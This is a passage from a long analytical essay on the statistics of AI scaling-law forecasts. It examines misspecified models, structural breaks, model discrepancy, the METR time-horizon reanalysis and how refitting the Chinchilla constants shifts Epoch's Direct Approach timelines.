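or when |c| is less than σ/√14, which is about 0.27σ. This threshold is exactly one standard error of the estimated curvature. Shmueli's appendix gives a general condition for when dropping terms from a linear model improves its predictions, and for these five runs it reduces to the same threshold.

The table shows how well the line forecasts the expected result at x = 4 for several values of the true curvature. The mean squared error excludes the noise of the new run. For the quadratic, it is 15.8σ² whatever the curvature. The interval is the line's nominal 95 percent interval for the expected result, and the last column gives the chance that a standard 5 percent test detects the curvature. All figures assume that the forecaster knows σ.

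| True curvature c | Line's mean squared error | Line's 95% interval covers the truth | Test detects the curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8σ² | 95% | 5% (false alarms) |
| 0.10σ | 3.8σ² | 82% | 7% |
| 0.20σ | 9.6σ² | 45% | 12% |
| 0.27σ | 15.8σ² | 20% | 17% |
| 0.53σ | 57.8σ² | under 0.1% | 52% |

When c is 0.2σ, the line forecasts better than the quadratic, with a mean squared error about 40 percent lower. But the line's 95 percent interval extends only 2.6σ either side of the forecast, while the bias alone is 2.8σ, so the interval covers the truth only about 45 percent of the time. The quadratic's interval is three times as wide and covers the truth 95 percent of the time. A forecaster who has to estimate σ from the scatter around the line will get a wider interval that misses less often, but still more than 5 percent of the time.

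So a forecaster may have good reason to use the line's forecast but not its interval. It is easy to accept both by mistake, because standard software prints them together. The software calculates the interval by assuming that the line is the true form, but the case for using the forecast doesn't rely on that assumption.

The line usually loses its advantage once the curvature is large enough to detect clearly. At c = 0.53σ, or two standard errors, a test detects the curvature about half the time, and the line's mean squared error is nearly four times the quadratic's. But at 0.2σ the test misses the curvature 88 percent of the time, so a forecaster who finds no significant curvature still can't trust the line's interval.

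In this example, the distance of the extrapolation doesn't affect which model predicts better. The line's bias at any x is c(x² − 2), and the quadratic's extra variance is (x² − 2)²σ²/14. The squared bias and the extra variance are both proportional to (x² − 2)², so the threshold for |c| is σ/√14 at every distance, although choosing the wrong model adds more error further out.

If the laboratory repeats each of its five runs three more times, the threshold halves, because extra runs reduce variance but not bias. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the simpler model: noisy data, small samples, a narrow range of measurements, and omitted effects that are weak or closely correlated with the effects already in the model. A forecaster working from a dozen published models may well meet these conditions, but a laboratory with hundreds of controlled runs has much less reason to use a formula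 it knows to be wrong.

*Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the Chinchilla formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, once with separate exponents for model size and data and once with the two exponents forced to be equal. Other fits suggest that the exponents differ, so the restriction is probably false. The restriction slightly improved predictions for a model with 268 million parameters but worsened them for models with 67 million and 134 million. These mixed results are roughly what one would expect near the threshold, where the restriction reduces error from variance by about as much as it adds error from bias.

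### When the richer model is wrong too

The five-run example favors the quadratic by assuming it is the true form. Real forecasters choose between a simple model and a more complex one, both of them wrong, so the complex model has bias as well as high variance.

A model that forecasts better at one scale can lose its advantage at larger scales, even when the data have no noise. The invented losses from the first section were 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9 nats at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and they approach a floor of 1.7. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line and a quadratic to the logarithm of these losses against the logarithm of compute. At 10^26 FLOP the true loss is 1.80 nats, and the quadratic's forecast of 1.85 is much closer than the line's 1.64. But a quadratic that flattens out must eventually turn back up, and this one has loss rising with compute beyond about 5×10^25 FLOP. By 10^30 FLOP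 the quadratic's forecast is almost 0.5 nats too high, and the line's is too low by about the same amount.

A power law with a floor would have been right at every scale, but the three points alone are not enough to identify it. A forecaster who adds a term to a model therefore needs some reason to expect that term to give sensible predictions beyond the data. For the floor, the reason is that some of the loss is irreducible.

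### How errors in small runs reach the forecast

The variance formula treats every run's noise alike, but some runs have much more influence on a forecast than others. *Small-Scale Experiments* works this out for a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes. The forecast at a scale u* is a weighted sum of the K measured results, and the weight on the result at scale u_j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

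where ū is the average of the measured scales and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. If the result at u_j is off by some amount, the forecast is off by h_j times that amount. For the five runs above, with a forecast at x = 4, the weights are as follows. The quadratic's weights come from adding x² − 2 to the line's.

| Run at x = | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the line's forecast | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
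| Weight in the quadratic's forecast | 1.4 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.4 | 3.0 |

The squared weights sum to 1.8 for the line and 15.8 for the quadratic, matching the two variances above. An error in the largest run shifts the line's forecast by the same amount and the quadratic's by three times as much.

A systematic error can make forecasts from the line and the quadratic disagree sharply, because it can push them in opposite directions. Suppose the laboratory chooses a poor learning rate for its smallest model, so that the loss comes out too high. The line then slopes down too steeply, and its forecast for the large run is too optimistic by 0.6 times the error. The quadratic's forecast is too pessimistic by 1.4 times the error.

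Such mistakes are likely because small models are harder to tune. *Small-Scale Experiments* tried many random combinations of training settings at each model size. Only 7.9 percent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, the results showed no scaling law. One appeared at 64 combinations but was accurate only at 256. An incomplete search can only leave the measured loss too high, so this error doesn't average out as ordinary noise does.

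The same paper derives how a laboratory should spread its effort across scales. In its example, a laboratory fits a line to results at four equally spaced scales and forecasts one step beyond them. The forecast weights the four results, from smallest scale to largest, by −½, 0, ½ and 1, so an error at the second scale has no effect and an error at the largest changes the forecast by the full amount. The best plan makes the most runs at the smallest scale, where each takes little compute, but uses the most compute at the largest. The plan is designed to minimise error at the target scale, and the researchers note that this need not produce the most accurate scaling law overall.

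Small runs leave the floor uncertain even with this much tuning, as they did for Porian's group. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples, each with 128 runs at each of four sizes, the estimated floors differed greatly.

This affected a practical comparison between two network designs, post-norm and pre-norm, which differ in where they place the normalisation layers that keep the network's internal values at a steady scale. The fitted laws implied that post-norm would eventually win, at sizes beyond those the researchers had trained, if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. Both versions predicted the held-out models about equally well. The researchers preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better at sizes near those they had trained and partly because it was easier to tune. That seems the right way to decide when the extrapolations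 conflict.

### Structural breaks

So far the relation between compute and results has stayed fixed. In economics, relations between variables often change. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry distinguish a misspecified model from a structural break, which is a change in the process being modeled, and argue that breaks cause most serious forecast failures.

They first consider a stable economy. If a model leaves out some influence on the economy, the average effect of that influence ends up in the model's constant term. As long as that average stays the same, the forecasts are right on average. They are less precise than they could be, but the forecaster can tell how imprecise from the model's past errors.

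After a shift in the average level, repeating the last observed value can predict better than using the old mean. Suppose a quantity has varied around a mean of μ with noise σ, and the mean jumps by δ. Forecasts that use the old mean then have an expected squared error of σ² + δ² until someone re-estimates the model. Repeating the last value gives an expected squared error of 2σ², because both the last value and the next contain noise. That error is higher than the old mean's before the shift, but lower once there is one observation from after the shift, provided δ is larger than σ.

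Many economic models also contain a term that pulls forecasts back towards a long-run equilibrium. Hendry (2005) explains that when the equilibrium moves, these forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. A model without this term fits the past less well but adapts sooner to the shift. Another remedy is to keep the model and forecast only the change from the latest observation. Both remedies reduce bias but increase variance.

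Clements, Hendry and a colleague tested crude forecasting methods on UK data from the recession that began in 2008. The models that best fitted output growth up to 2007 made large errors from 2008 to 2011, while adjusted versions that worked from recent changes avoided systematic failure. Unemployment responded surprisingly little to the recession, so the ordinary models forecast it well and the adjustments gave no benefit. Crude methods protect against large errors when conditions change suddenly, but they sacrifice some accuracy in calm periods, when that protection is unnecessary.

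The same kind of shift can happen with a scaling law. Suppose a law predicts a loss of 2.0 nats for a certain amount of compute, and developers with a better training recipe reach 1.9. A forecaster who keeps using the old curve will be too pessimistic about every later model. The forecaster may do better to start from 1.9 and take only the slope from the old law, even though nobody believes the resulting curve is the true relation.

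This research can only partly reassure AI forecasters, for two reasons. First, the claim that misspecification is mostly harmless assumes that future conditions resemble past ones on average, but scaling forecasts are meant for compute far outside the past range. In the five-run example, the line's errors average zero over the five runs, but its bias at x = 4 is 14c. Second, Clements and Hendry show that their adjustments help only after a break has appeared in the data. The adjustments can't correct for breaks that come after a forecast is published, and many forecasts of AI capability look five or ten years ahead.

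### More data and a wrong value

White's result implies that more data brings a wrong model's constants closer to their best-fitting values, which need not be the true ones. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) shows how misleading this can be with a well-known example from the statistics of computer simulations, a simple machine that turns effort into work. A researcher models the work as the machine's efficiency, β, times the effort. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the machine also loses some work to friction, which the model ignores.

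As an illustration, suppose friction reduces the work at effort x to 0.65x/(1 + x/20), and the researcher takes evenly spaced measurements at efforts from 0.2 to 4. The best-fitting β is then between 0.56 and 0.57. With eleven measurements and a noise of 0.1, the 95 percent interval for β runs from about 0.54 to 0.59, which excludes the true value. With 1,100 measurements, the interval is a tenth as wide and still excludes it.

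The fitted β is wrong, but it predicts better than the true one. At an effort of 8, twice the largest measured, the machine does 3.7 units of work. The model predicts 4.5 with the fitted β and 5.2 with the true one. The fitted value would mislead engineers who wanted to know the machine's frictionless efficiency, but a forecaster who has to use this model should keep it. Similarly, a scaling-law exponent that gives good predictions in a flawed formula may not describe anything real, and it may stop predicting well in a different formula.

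Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) used this machine to study model discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and a model at its best parameter values. O'Hagan credits the idea to a 2001 paper that he wrote with Marc Kennedy. The remedy is to add a term for the discrepancy. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of lecture slides on the machine, gives the expanded model as

z_i = βx_i + δ(x_i) + ε_i

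where z_i is the measured work at effort x_i, ε_i is measurement noise, and δ(x) is an unknown smooth curve. The researcher doesn't choose a formula for δ. Instead, a Gaussian process describes it, which is a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points have similar values. Here the distribution is centred on zero.

With the extra term, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan got correct predictions within the range of the data. But they recovered the true β only when they also included realistic prior information about δ, because the measurements show only the sum of βx and δ(x). If β is too low by 0.05, adding 0.05 to δ for each unit of effort makes up the difference exactly, so these values fit any amount of data as well as the true ones do. Knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that friction never adds work, can help distinguish them.

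The discrepancy term, δ, helps less beyond the range of the data, which is where O'Hagan thinks discrepancy matters most. Within the measured range, the data closely constrain the sum of the model's prediction and δ. Outside it, the forecast depends on what the researcher assumed about how δ behaves, and the data provide little evidence about that. A forecaster could add such a term to a scaling law, and the wider band would reflect the uncertainty better than the usual one. But at a thousand times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the width of the band would depend mostly on the forecaster's judgement.

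### Four growth curves that fit equally well

If error bars from a wrong model can't be trusted, comparing how well several models fit can still reveal little about which one is right. A statistical reanalysis from early 2026 shows this using data from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives AI models tasks that would take a skilled person anything from seconds to many hours. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

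To calculate time horizons, METR first fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of completing a task to the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. A straight line means the horizons grow exponentially, and in the data used for the reanalysis they doubled about every four months.

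The reanalysis combined the two steps in one Bayesian model, based on a method examiners use to estimate students' ability from questions of varying difficulty. It also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR's method does not. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI models as a typical task almost five times as long.

The analyst then tried four curves for the growth of ability over time: METR's straight line, a quadratic and a power law that both allowed faster-than-exponential growth, and a saturating curve that levelled off. All four had a Brier score of about 0.067. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Predicting each result from all the others didn't distinguish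 the curves either.

The straight line, the quadratic and the power law all eventually reach any time horizon, though at different dates, but the saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. The same data can therefore support a forecast that AI systems will soon do month-long projects or a forecast that they probably never will, depending on which curve the forecaster assumed before looking at the data.

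The test that left results out was weak because those results came from the same period as the rest. To distinguish between the curves, an analyst would need to leave out the newest AI models, and a few years of data don't include many of them.

A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis had used only part of METR's data, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected the longer record to favour the straight line and a slightly faster power law over the other two curves. The objection was sensible, since doubling the distance between the runs in the five-run example would make the estimate of curvature four times as precise. But when the analyst refitted the curves to all the data, the scores were even closer together, and the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. A longer record helps only if one process generated all of it, and the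 kink looks more like one of Clements and Hendry's structural breaks.

The exchange also covered the 80 percent time horizon, which can be defined by a task of average difficulty for its length or by a random task of that length. The second definition gives a lower figure because some tasks are unusually hard for their length. In the reanalysis, the two figures differed by roughly a factor of ten. The analyst first thought METR used the average-difficulty definition, but withdrew the claim when the METR researcher explained that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition.

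A tenfold disagreement between definitions matters much less to the forecast than the choice of curve. When the analyst gave equal weight to the two faster-than-exponential curves, changing the definition moved the forecast date for a very long horizon by only about 0.9 years. Changing the definition shifts the whole curve up or down, and a steep curve soon makes up the difference, whereas the error from a wrong shape keeps growing.

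A statistician who works with METR pointed to a more basic weakness. By a rough count, people had completed only about five of the thirty longest tasks, and METR had estimated how long the others would take. The horizons of the newest models depend most on these long tasks, and the newest models have the most influence on any extrapolation, so errors in the least certain measurements distort the forecast most.

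### Whether small structural errors ruin probability forecasts

In all these examples, the damage from a wrong form builds up gradually with distance. The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and two co-authors argued in 2014 that it can be much more sudden. Their example is a pond of fish. Let p be the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A modeller believes that next year's population will be 4p(1 − p). The true rule is

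0.9 × 4p(1 − p) + 0.1 × (16/5) × p(1 − 2p² + p³)

which never differs from the modeller's rule by more than 0.005 in a single year. If both start from p = 0.3, they give 0.84 after one year. After eight years they give 0.45 for the model and 0.35 for the real pond, and after ten years 0.04 and 0.35. Each year's output is the next year's input, and small differences roughly double each time on average.

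Forecasters have long known that errors in the starting point can grow this way, so they run a model from many slightly different starting points and report the spread of outcomes as probabilities. Frigg, Smith and their co-authors argued that this doesn't work when the model's form is wrong. The runs move away from the truth together, so after several steps the model assigns high probability to outcomes that won't happen and almost none to the outcome that will. Anyone who set betting odds by these probabilities would lose heavily to someone who knew the true rule. They concluded, with climate projections particularly in mind, that people should be reluctant to base decisions on detailed probabilities from nonlinear models with structural errors.

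The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that if the argument means only that an imperfect nonlinear model can give bad probabilities, it is true but doesn't show whether any particular model does. If it means that such models generally do, then one example chosen for its chaotic behaviour can't establish it, and the claim would count against much successful science. They also objected that the mathematical theorems in this area concern whether a system's long-run behaviour keeps its general character when its equations change slightly, not how quickly forecasts go wrong or by how much. And the pond forecaster wants the exact population in a particular year, whereas climate scientists mostly ask about averages over decades.

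Winsberg and Goodwin have the stronger argument on the general claim. Whether a small structural error ruins a forecast depends on the system and the question, so critics have to make their case for each model. But the pond example does show that a nearly correct model need not give nearly correct probabilities.

Unlike in the pond example, an error in the form of a scaling law doesn't double at every step, because the forecaster calculates the loss at 10^28 FLOP directly from the formula, without using the loss at 10^27. In the five-run example, the error grows with the square of the distance, which is serious but much slower. Forecasts in which AI systems speed up AI research are closer to the pond, because progress in one year becomes an input to progress in the next. A small error in the assumed strength of this feedback can compound. To find out whether it does, a forecaster would need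 to rerun the model with slightly different equations as well as different starting values.

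## Epoch's Direct Approach: a forecast built on a poorly fitted law

Epoch AI's Direct Approach extends the Chinchilla formula far beyond Hoffmann's runs, until the predicted loss is low enough to count as human-level performance. It then converts that loss into training compute and the compute into a date. In 2024, a team at Epoch that included both inventors of the method found that Hoffmann's group had estimated the formula's constants badly. The error is less than 3 percent of the total loss at Chinchilla's scale, but it changes the compute threshold about a hundredfold.

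### From loss to a date

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that a model is competent at a task if its work can't be distinguished from a competent human's. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's chess from another grandmaster's, and almost every game ends sooner, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. Epoch wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It expected such AI to come from automating science, so it chose writing scientific papers as the task.

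Information theory connects this idea to loss:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the probability distribution of human text and q is the model's. H(p, q) is the model's loss on human text. H(p) is the entropy of human text, or how unpredictable it is even to an ideal predictor. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that White used for the gap between a model and reality. The Chinchilla formula also splits the loss into two parts, a floor E and a reducible loss R, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat E as the entropy and R as the divergence.

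Now suppose an ideal judge, who knows both distributions, reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a human or the model wrote it. The judge starts at even odds and updates them after each token by Bayes' rule. On average, each token moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by about R. The judge stops at 90 percent confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.20. One time in ten the judge stops on the wrong side, so the average movement is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76, and the expected number of tokens is

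K ≈ 1.76/R

The judge needs about 8 tokens when R is 0.23 nats, roughly Chinchilla's value under Hoffmann's constants, and 176 tokens when R is 0.01.

Human judges do much worse, because nobody knows these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu divide each of the judge's updates by a constant "slowdown factor", which multiplies the number of tokens the judge needs by the same constant. They had no measurement of this factor, so they polled Epoch's staff. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the poll gave a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. With a slowdown factor of 53, a human judge needs about 9,300 tokens when R is 0.01.

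The forecaster must also decide how many tokens of text the model has to produce without the judge telling it apart from human writing. Epoch started from the length of an average scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, and another staff poll gave an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The geometric mean of those two bounds is about 21,000. With a slowdown of 53, fooling a judge over a text of that length requires a reducible loss of about 0.0044.

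Epoch uses the scaling law to convert the required loss into compute. When a developer splits compute optimally, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. This condition and the required value of R determine N and D, and 6ND gives the compute. Epoch then simulates many futures with different growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the threshold. Epoch also shifts probability away from low thresholds, because developers have already trained models with that much compute and none was transformative.

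### An upper bound with conditions

Barnett and Besiroglu call the threshold an upper bound because a model can be competent without passing for human. A superhuman Go program, for example, is easy to tell from a human player. AI might also transform science without imitating scientists, or transform society by some route other than science. In each case, transformative AI could need less compute than the method estimates.

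Because the method gives an upper bound, the forecasts built on it use lower values. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, a forum post introducing the method, Barnett took 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound but put his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35. The interactive model makes a similar adjustment automatically by multiplying each threshold's distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so 10^35 becomes about 10^32.1. Epoch defends this by saying that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, which is a judgement rather than a result.

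Epoch described the Direct Approach as "a theoretical framework that can hopefully inform AI timelines", and Barnett thought it would most likely turn out useless for forecasting. He still preferred it to the Biological Anchors forecast, whose compute estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu also argued that researchers could test their method on simpler tasks, such as chess, long before anyone builds transformative AI. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, approved of the approach but suggested labelling its output more clearly as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute.

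If these conditions fail, the threshold may not be an upper bound. One condition is that E is the entropy of human text. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Barnett's post objected that E is only the lowest loss that one architecture and training method can approach on one collection of text. Barnett agreed that Hoffmann's models might never reach the true entropy, partly because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text, but he didn't think this was fatal.

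An error in the fitted floor could invalidate the bound. If the true entropy were 0.05 nats below that floor, the divergence could never fall below 0.05, however large the model. An ideal judge would then need at most 35 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need fewer than 1,900, so no amount of compute would let that kind of model pass for human over a whole paper.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) converts Hoffmann's floor to 0.54 bits per character and compares it with other estimates of the entropy of English, most of which are near 0.8. But most of those estimates are upper limits, derived from how well people or programs can guess or compress text. By the same conversion, Chinchilla's own loss is only about 0.6 bits per character, so the entropy of the text it predicted can't be as high as 0.8. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Hoffmann's floor is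 too low, though it does show that the right value is poorly known.

Another condition is that human judges behave like slow versions of the ideal judge. Sempere found this irritating, because people could notice that they update too slowly and correct for it. He also pointed out that a model's output might be nearly perfect except for an occasional clear giveaway, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures.

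The calculation can greatly overestimate how much text a judge needs to tell a model's writing from a human's. Suppose a model's text matches human writing except for one phrase that appears about once in a thousand tokens and that people almost never write. Loss is averaged over human text, where the phrase hardly ever occurs, so this flaw adds only about 0.001 nats. The formula then implies that a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 93,000 tokens to identify the model, although anyone who recognises the phrase would need only about a thousand.

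The scaling law also describes internet text, and Barnett acknowledged that he had no equivalent law for scientific papers. Other readers doubted that a system could do research by learning from text alone, without running experiments. Barnett replied that he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts. He agreed that assuming transformative AI would follow was questionable.

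### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

The 2023 report treated Hoffmann's formula and constants as exact, though it listed both as sources of uncertainty. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tested the constants. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a scatter plot in Hoffmann's paper. Each point's position gave a run's model size and compute, and the point's colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats.

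This yielded 245 of Hoffmann's 400 or more runs. In five of them, very large models were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded these five from their main analysis and followed Hoffmann's method to fit the same formula to the other 240. The new constants fitted better than Hoffmann's, and E and β differed from his values by far more than chance would explain.

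Hoffmann's error bars were also suspiciously narrow. The paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. With 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80 percent interval about fifty times as wide. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or some 600,000.

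The constants had two faults. First, the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this raises the data penalty by about 13 percent at 10^11 tokens. The unrounded value is still in comments in the paper's source file. Second, Hoffmann's group averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller totals made the optimisation program stop before it reached the best fit. The program also stopped early when they calculated the error bars, so the constants barely moved from their starting values each time and the estimates looked extremely precise. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

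This scaling law was wrong because its constants were poorly estimated. Hoffmann's constants implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, but the group trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio its other two methods recommended. The refitted formula also recommends about 20 and fits badly only on the five excluded runs, so the disagreement gives little reason to doubt the formula's form on Hoffmann's own data. However, the Chinchilla form did much worse on the newer Farseer runs.

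Barnett and Besiroglu worked on both papers, so the team had an obvious interest in the subject, but they were correcting an input to their own forecast. The confirmation from Hoffmann's side is also strong evidence that the original fit was wrong. The new constants' exact values are less certain, because they depend on an incomplete reconstruction and on leaving out five runs.

### A small error in loss and a large one in compute

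The table shows what three sets of constants imply. The first column uses Hoffmann's unrounded values, so Chinchilla's loss is slightly lower than the 1.937 nats calculated earlier from the rounded constants. The last two rows follow from the formula and the optimal split of compute.

| | Hoffmann's constants, unrounded | Refit to 240 runs | Refit to all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E (nats) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.89 |
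| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 | 463.3 and 0.345 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 | 12,530 and 0.452 |
| Chinchilla's total loss (nats) | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Compute for a reducible loss of 0.01 (FLOP) | 10^32.5 | 10^30.5 | 10^29.3 |

The first two sets of constants give total losses for Chinchilla that differ by only 2.8 percent, because both describe roughly the same runs. But the refit has a higher irreducible loss, so it makes Chinchilla's reducible loss about 30 percent smaller. Someone predicting the loss of a similar model could use either set. The Direct Approach uses only the reducible loss, and estimates how much compute would shrink it to a small fraction of its present size.

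Reaching a reducible loss of 0.01 takes about a hundredth as much compute with the refitted constants as with Hoffmann's. Around half of this difference, in orders of magnitude, arises because the refitted constants place Chinchilla closer to the irreducible loss. The rest arises because they make loss fall faster as compute grows beyond Chinchilla's. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute with the refitted constants and 88 times as much with Hoffmann's.

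Rounding β caused most of the poor fit but little of the error in the threshold. Restoring the lost decimals closes nearly 90 percent of the gap in log-likelihood between the published constants and the refitted ones. However, it lowers the threshold only from 10^32.8 to 10^32.5 FLOP, which is about an eighth of the error in orders of magnitude. The optimisation fault, which hardly shows in a plot of the residuals, caused the rest.

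If the refit is right, Hoffmann's constants made the method's upper bound on compute too high, but a bound that is too high is still valid. The method didn't guarantee this, because the same fault could have made the bound too low if the optimiser had stopped at different values.

The refit also leaves the threshold uncertain. Its floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, three times the reducible loss at the threshold. Even a perfect measurement of a model's loss at the threshold couldn't show whether the loss was within 0.01 nats of the floor. Adding five runs to the 240 lowers the compute threshold by another factor of 14. Excluding runs that nobody would copy is reasonable, but a forecast this sensitive to them needs a wide error band.

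The interactive model attaches uncertainty to the constants, but not in a way that would have covered the error. Epoch AI gave B a standard deviation of 25 around 411, while the refitted B is 2,085. It gave β a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.28 and stated no link between the two. But β and B must rise or fall together for the curve to keep fitting the runs. If B stays at 411, raising β by one standard deviation cuts Chinchilla's data penalty from 0.16 nats to 0.04, and lowering β by the same amount raises the penalty to 0.66. Hoffmann's runs rule out both. The resulting band is wide, but much of its width comes from curves that don't fit the existing data.

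### How far the date moves

Epoch published its calculation as a Python notebook and an interactive web page. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies scenarios for the future of AI, reran the notebook with each set of constants.

| Constants | Median date | Probability by 2030 | Probability by 2050 | Median compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's | 2054 | 10% | 43% | 10^36 |
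| Refit to 240 runs | 2044 | 19% | 62% | 10^34 |
| Refit to all 245 runs | 2040 | 24% | 69% | 10^33 |

The hundredfold change in median compute matches the calculation above. The compute levels are higher than in that calculation, partly because Epoch's middle guess about judges requires a reducible loss of 0.0044 instead of 0.01, and probably also because the model discounts thresholds that developers have already passed.

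If compute kept growing fivefold a year, a factor of a hundred would move the date by less than three years. In the notebook it moved the median by ten years, probably because the model limits spending to a share of the world economy, so compute grows much more slowly by the 2040s than it does now.

Convergence Analysis warned that these dates are not a corrected version of Epoch's forecast. The notebook and the interactive model gave different results even with the same scaling law, apparently because they used different guesses about judges and generated the compute requirements differently. The interactive model's median was 2033, 21 years earlier than the notebook's, so switching between two versions of the same method moved the median about twice as far as the refit did.

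Changing the guesses about judges also changed the forecast date substantially. The interactive model's default 80 percent interval for the slowdown factor was 6.6 to 433. When Convergence Analysis narrowed the interval to between 5 and 100, which assumes better judges, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2033 to 2039. An interval of 2 to 5 moved the median to 2076. Requiring the AI to fool judges for ten times as long moved it to 2057. Changes that favored an earlier date had little effect, because the forecast assumes that transformative AI has not arrived yet and the median was already near.

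The scaling law explains this sensitivity. Fooling a judge for ten times as long requires cutting the reducible loss to a tenth, which takes about 3 million times as much compute with Hoffmann's constants and about 400,000 times as much with the refitted ones. The law's exponent makes the forecast sensitive to a bad fit, and even more sensitive to a bad guess about human judgement.

Liu made a rough estimate of the slowdown factor from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players were right 60 to 70 percent of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens from the other side. Liu compared this with how well an ideal judge should have done against GPT-4 and got a slowdown of between 5 and 14. The game used several AI models, but only GPT-4 had a usable compute estimate, and chatting with a bot is not the same as reading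 a paper. Liu's estimate is still the only one of these that uses data on human judges. Changing the slowdown from 53 to 10 would raise the compute threshold more than 10,000-fold under either set of constants.

With a slowdown of 10 and Hoffmann's constants, Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write convincing papers would cost about 200 years of world output. He concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT. This is a sensible way to read an upper bound, because if one route is absurdly expensive, we can infer little from its cost about when AI will arrive by another.

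*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from participants in a forecasting tournament. The model then gave a 53 percent probability of transformative AI by 2070 with inputs from superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, and 65 percent with inputs from experts. When asked for the probability directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent and the experts 16 percent. Both groups evidently didn't believe the model's conclusion even when it used their own forecasts, and a natural place to look for the source of the disagreement is the parts of the model they didn't supply.

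### The published model since the correction

When Besiroglu and colleagues announced the replication, they listed Epoch's own upper bound on compute among the results that relied on Hoffmann's constants. They said many such results might need revision. Convergence Analysis reported soon afterwards that Epoch intended to put the corrected constants into the interactive model.

The published model still uses 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. It also lists A as 306, which looks like a misprint of the 406.4 in Hoffmann's paper. If the calculation really uses 306, the compute threshold is too low by a little more than half. According to the last entry in the update log, from March 2024, Epoch switched off the interactive controls. The page has no notice that Epoch has corrected or retired the model.

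The default median has nevertheless moved, from 2036 in 2023 to 2033 in Convergence Analysis's tests and 2029 on the current page. The logged changes concern investment, algorithmic progress, software bugs and the treatment of the upper bound, but not the scaling law. The model still uses 10^25 FLOP as the size of the largest training run so far, although Grok 4 used about fifty times as much. Using the refitted constants would lower the threshold and make the forecast date earlier, but accounting for larger runs that weren't transformative would make it later.

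## From training loss to what models can do

The Direct Approach links loss to capability through an argument about how long a judge needs to tell a model's text from a person's. Most other forecasts that start from loss use test scores. The forecaster predicts a future model's loss from its compute, then uses existing models to estimate the score that corresponds to that loss. This second estimate would be uncertain even if the law for loss were perfect.

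### What an average over tokens leaves out

Loss is an average over every token in a large collection of text, most of which has little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard reasoning problem, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent where the old one gave it 1 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but this lowers the average by only 0.00045 nats, far too little for any published scaling law to predict. A law could be almost exactly right about loss and still be no help in predicting when models will learn this kind of reasoning.

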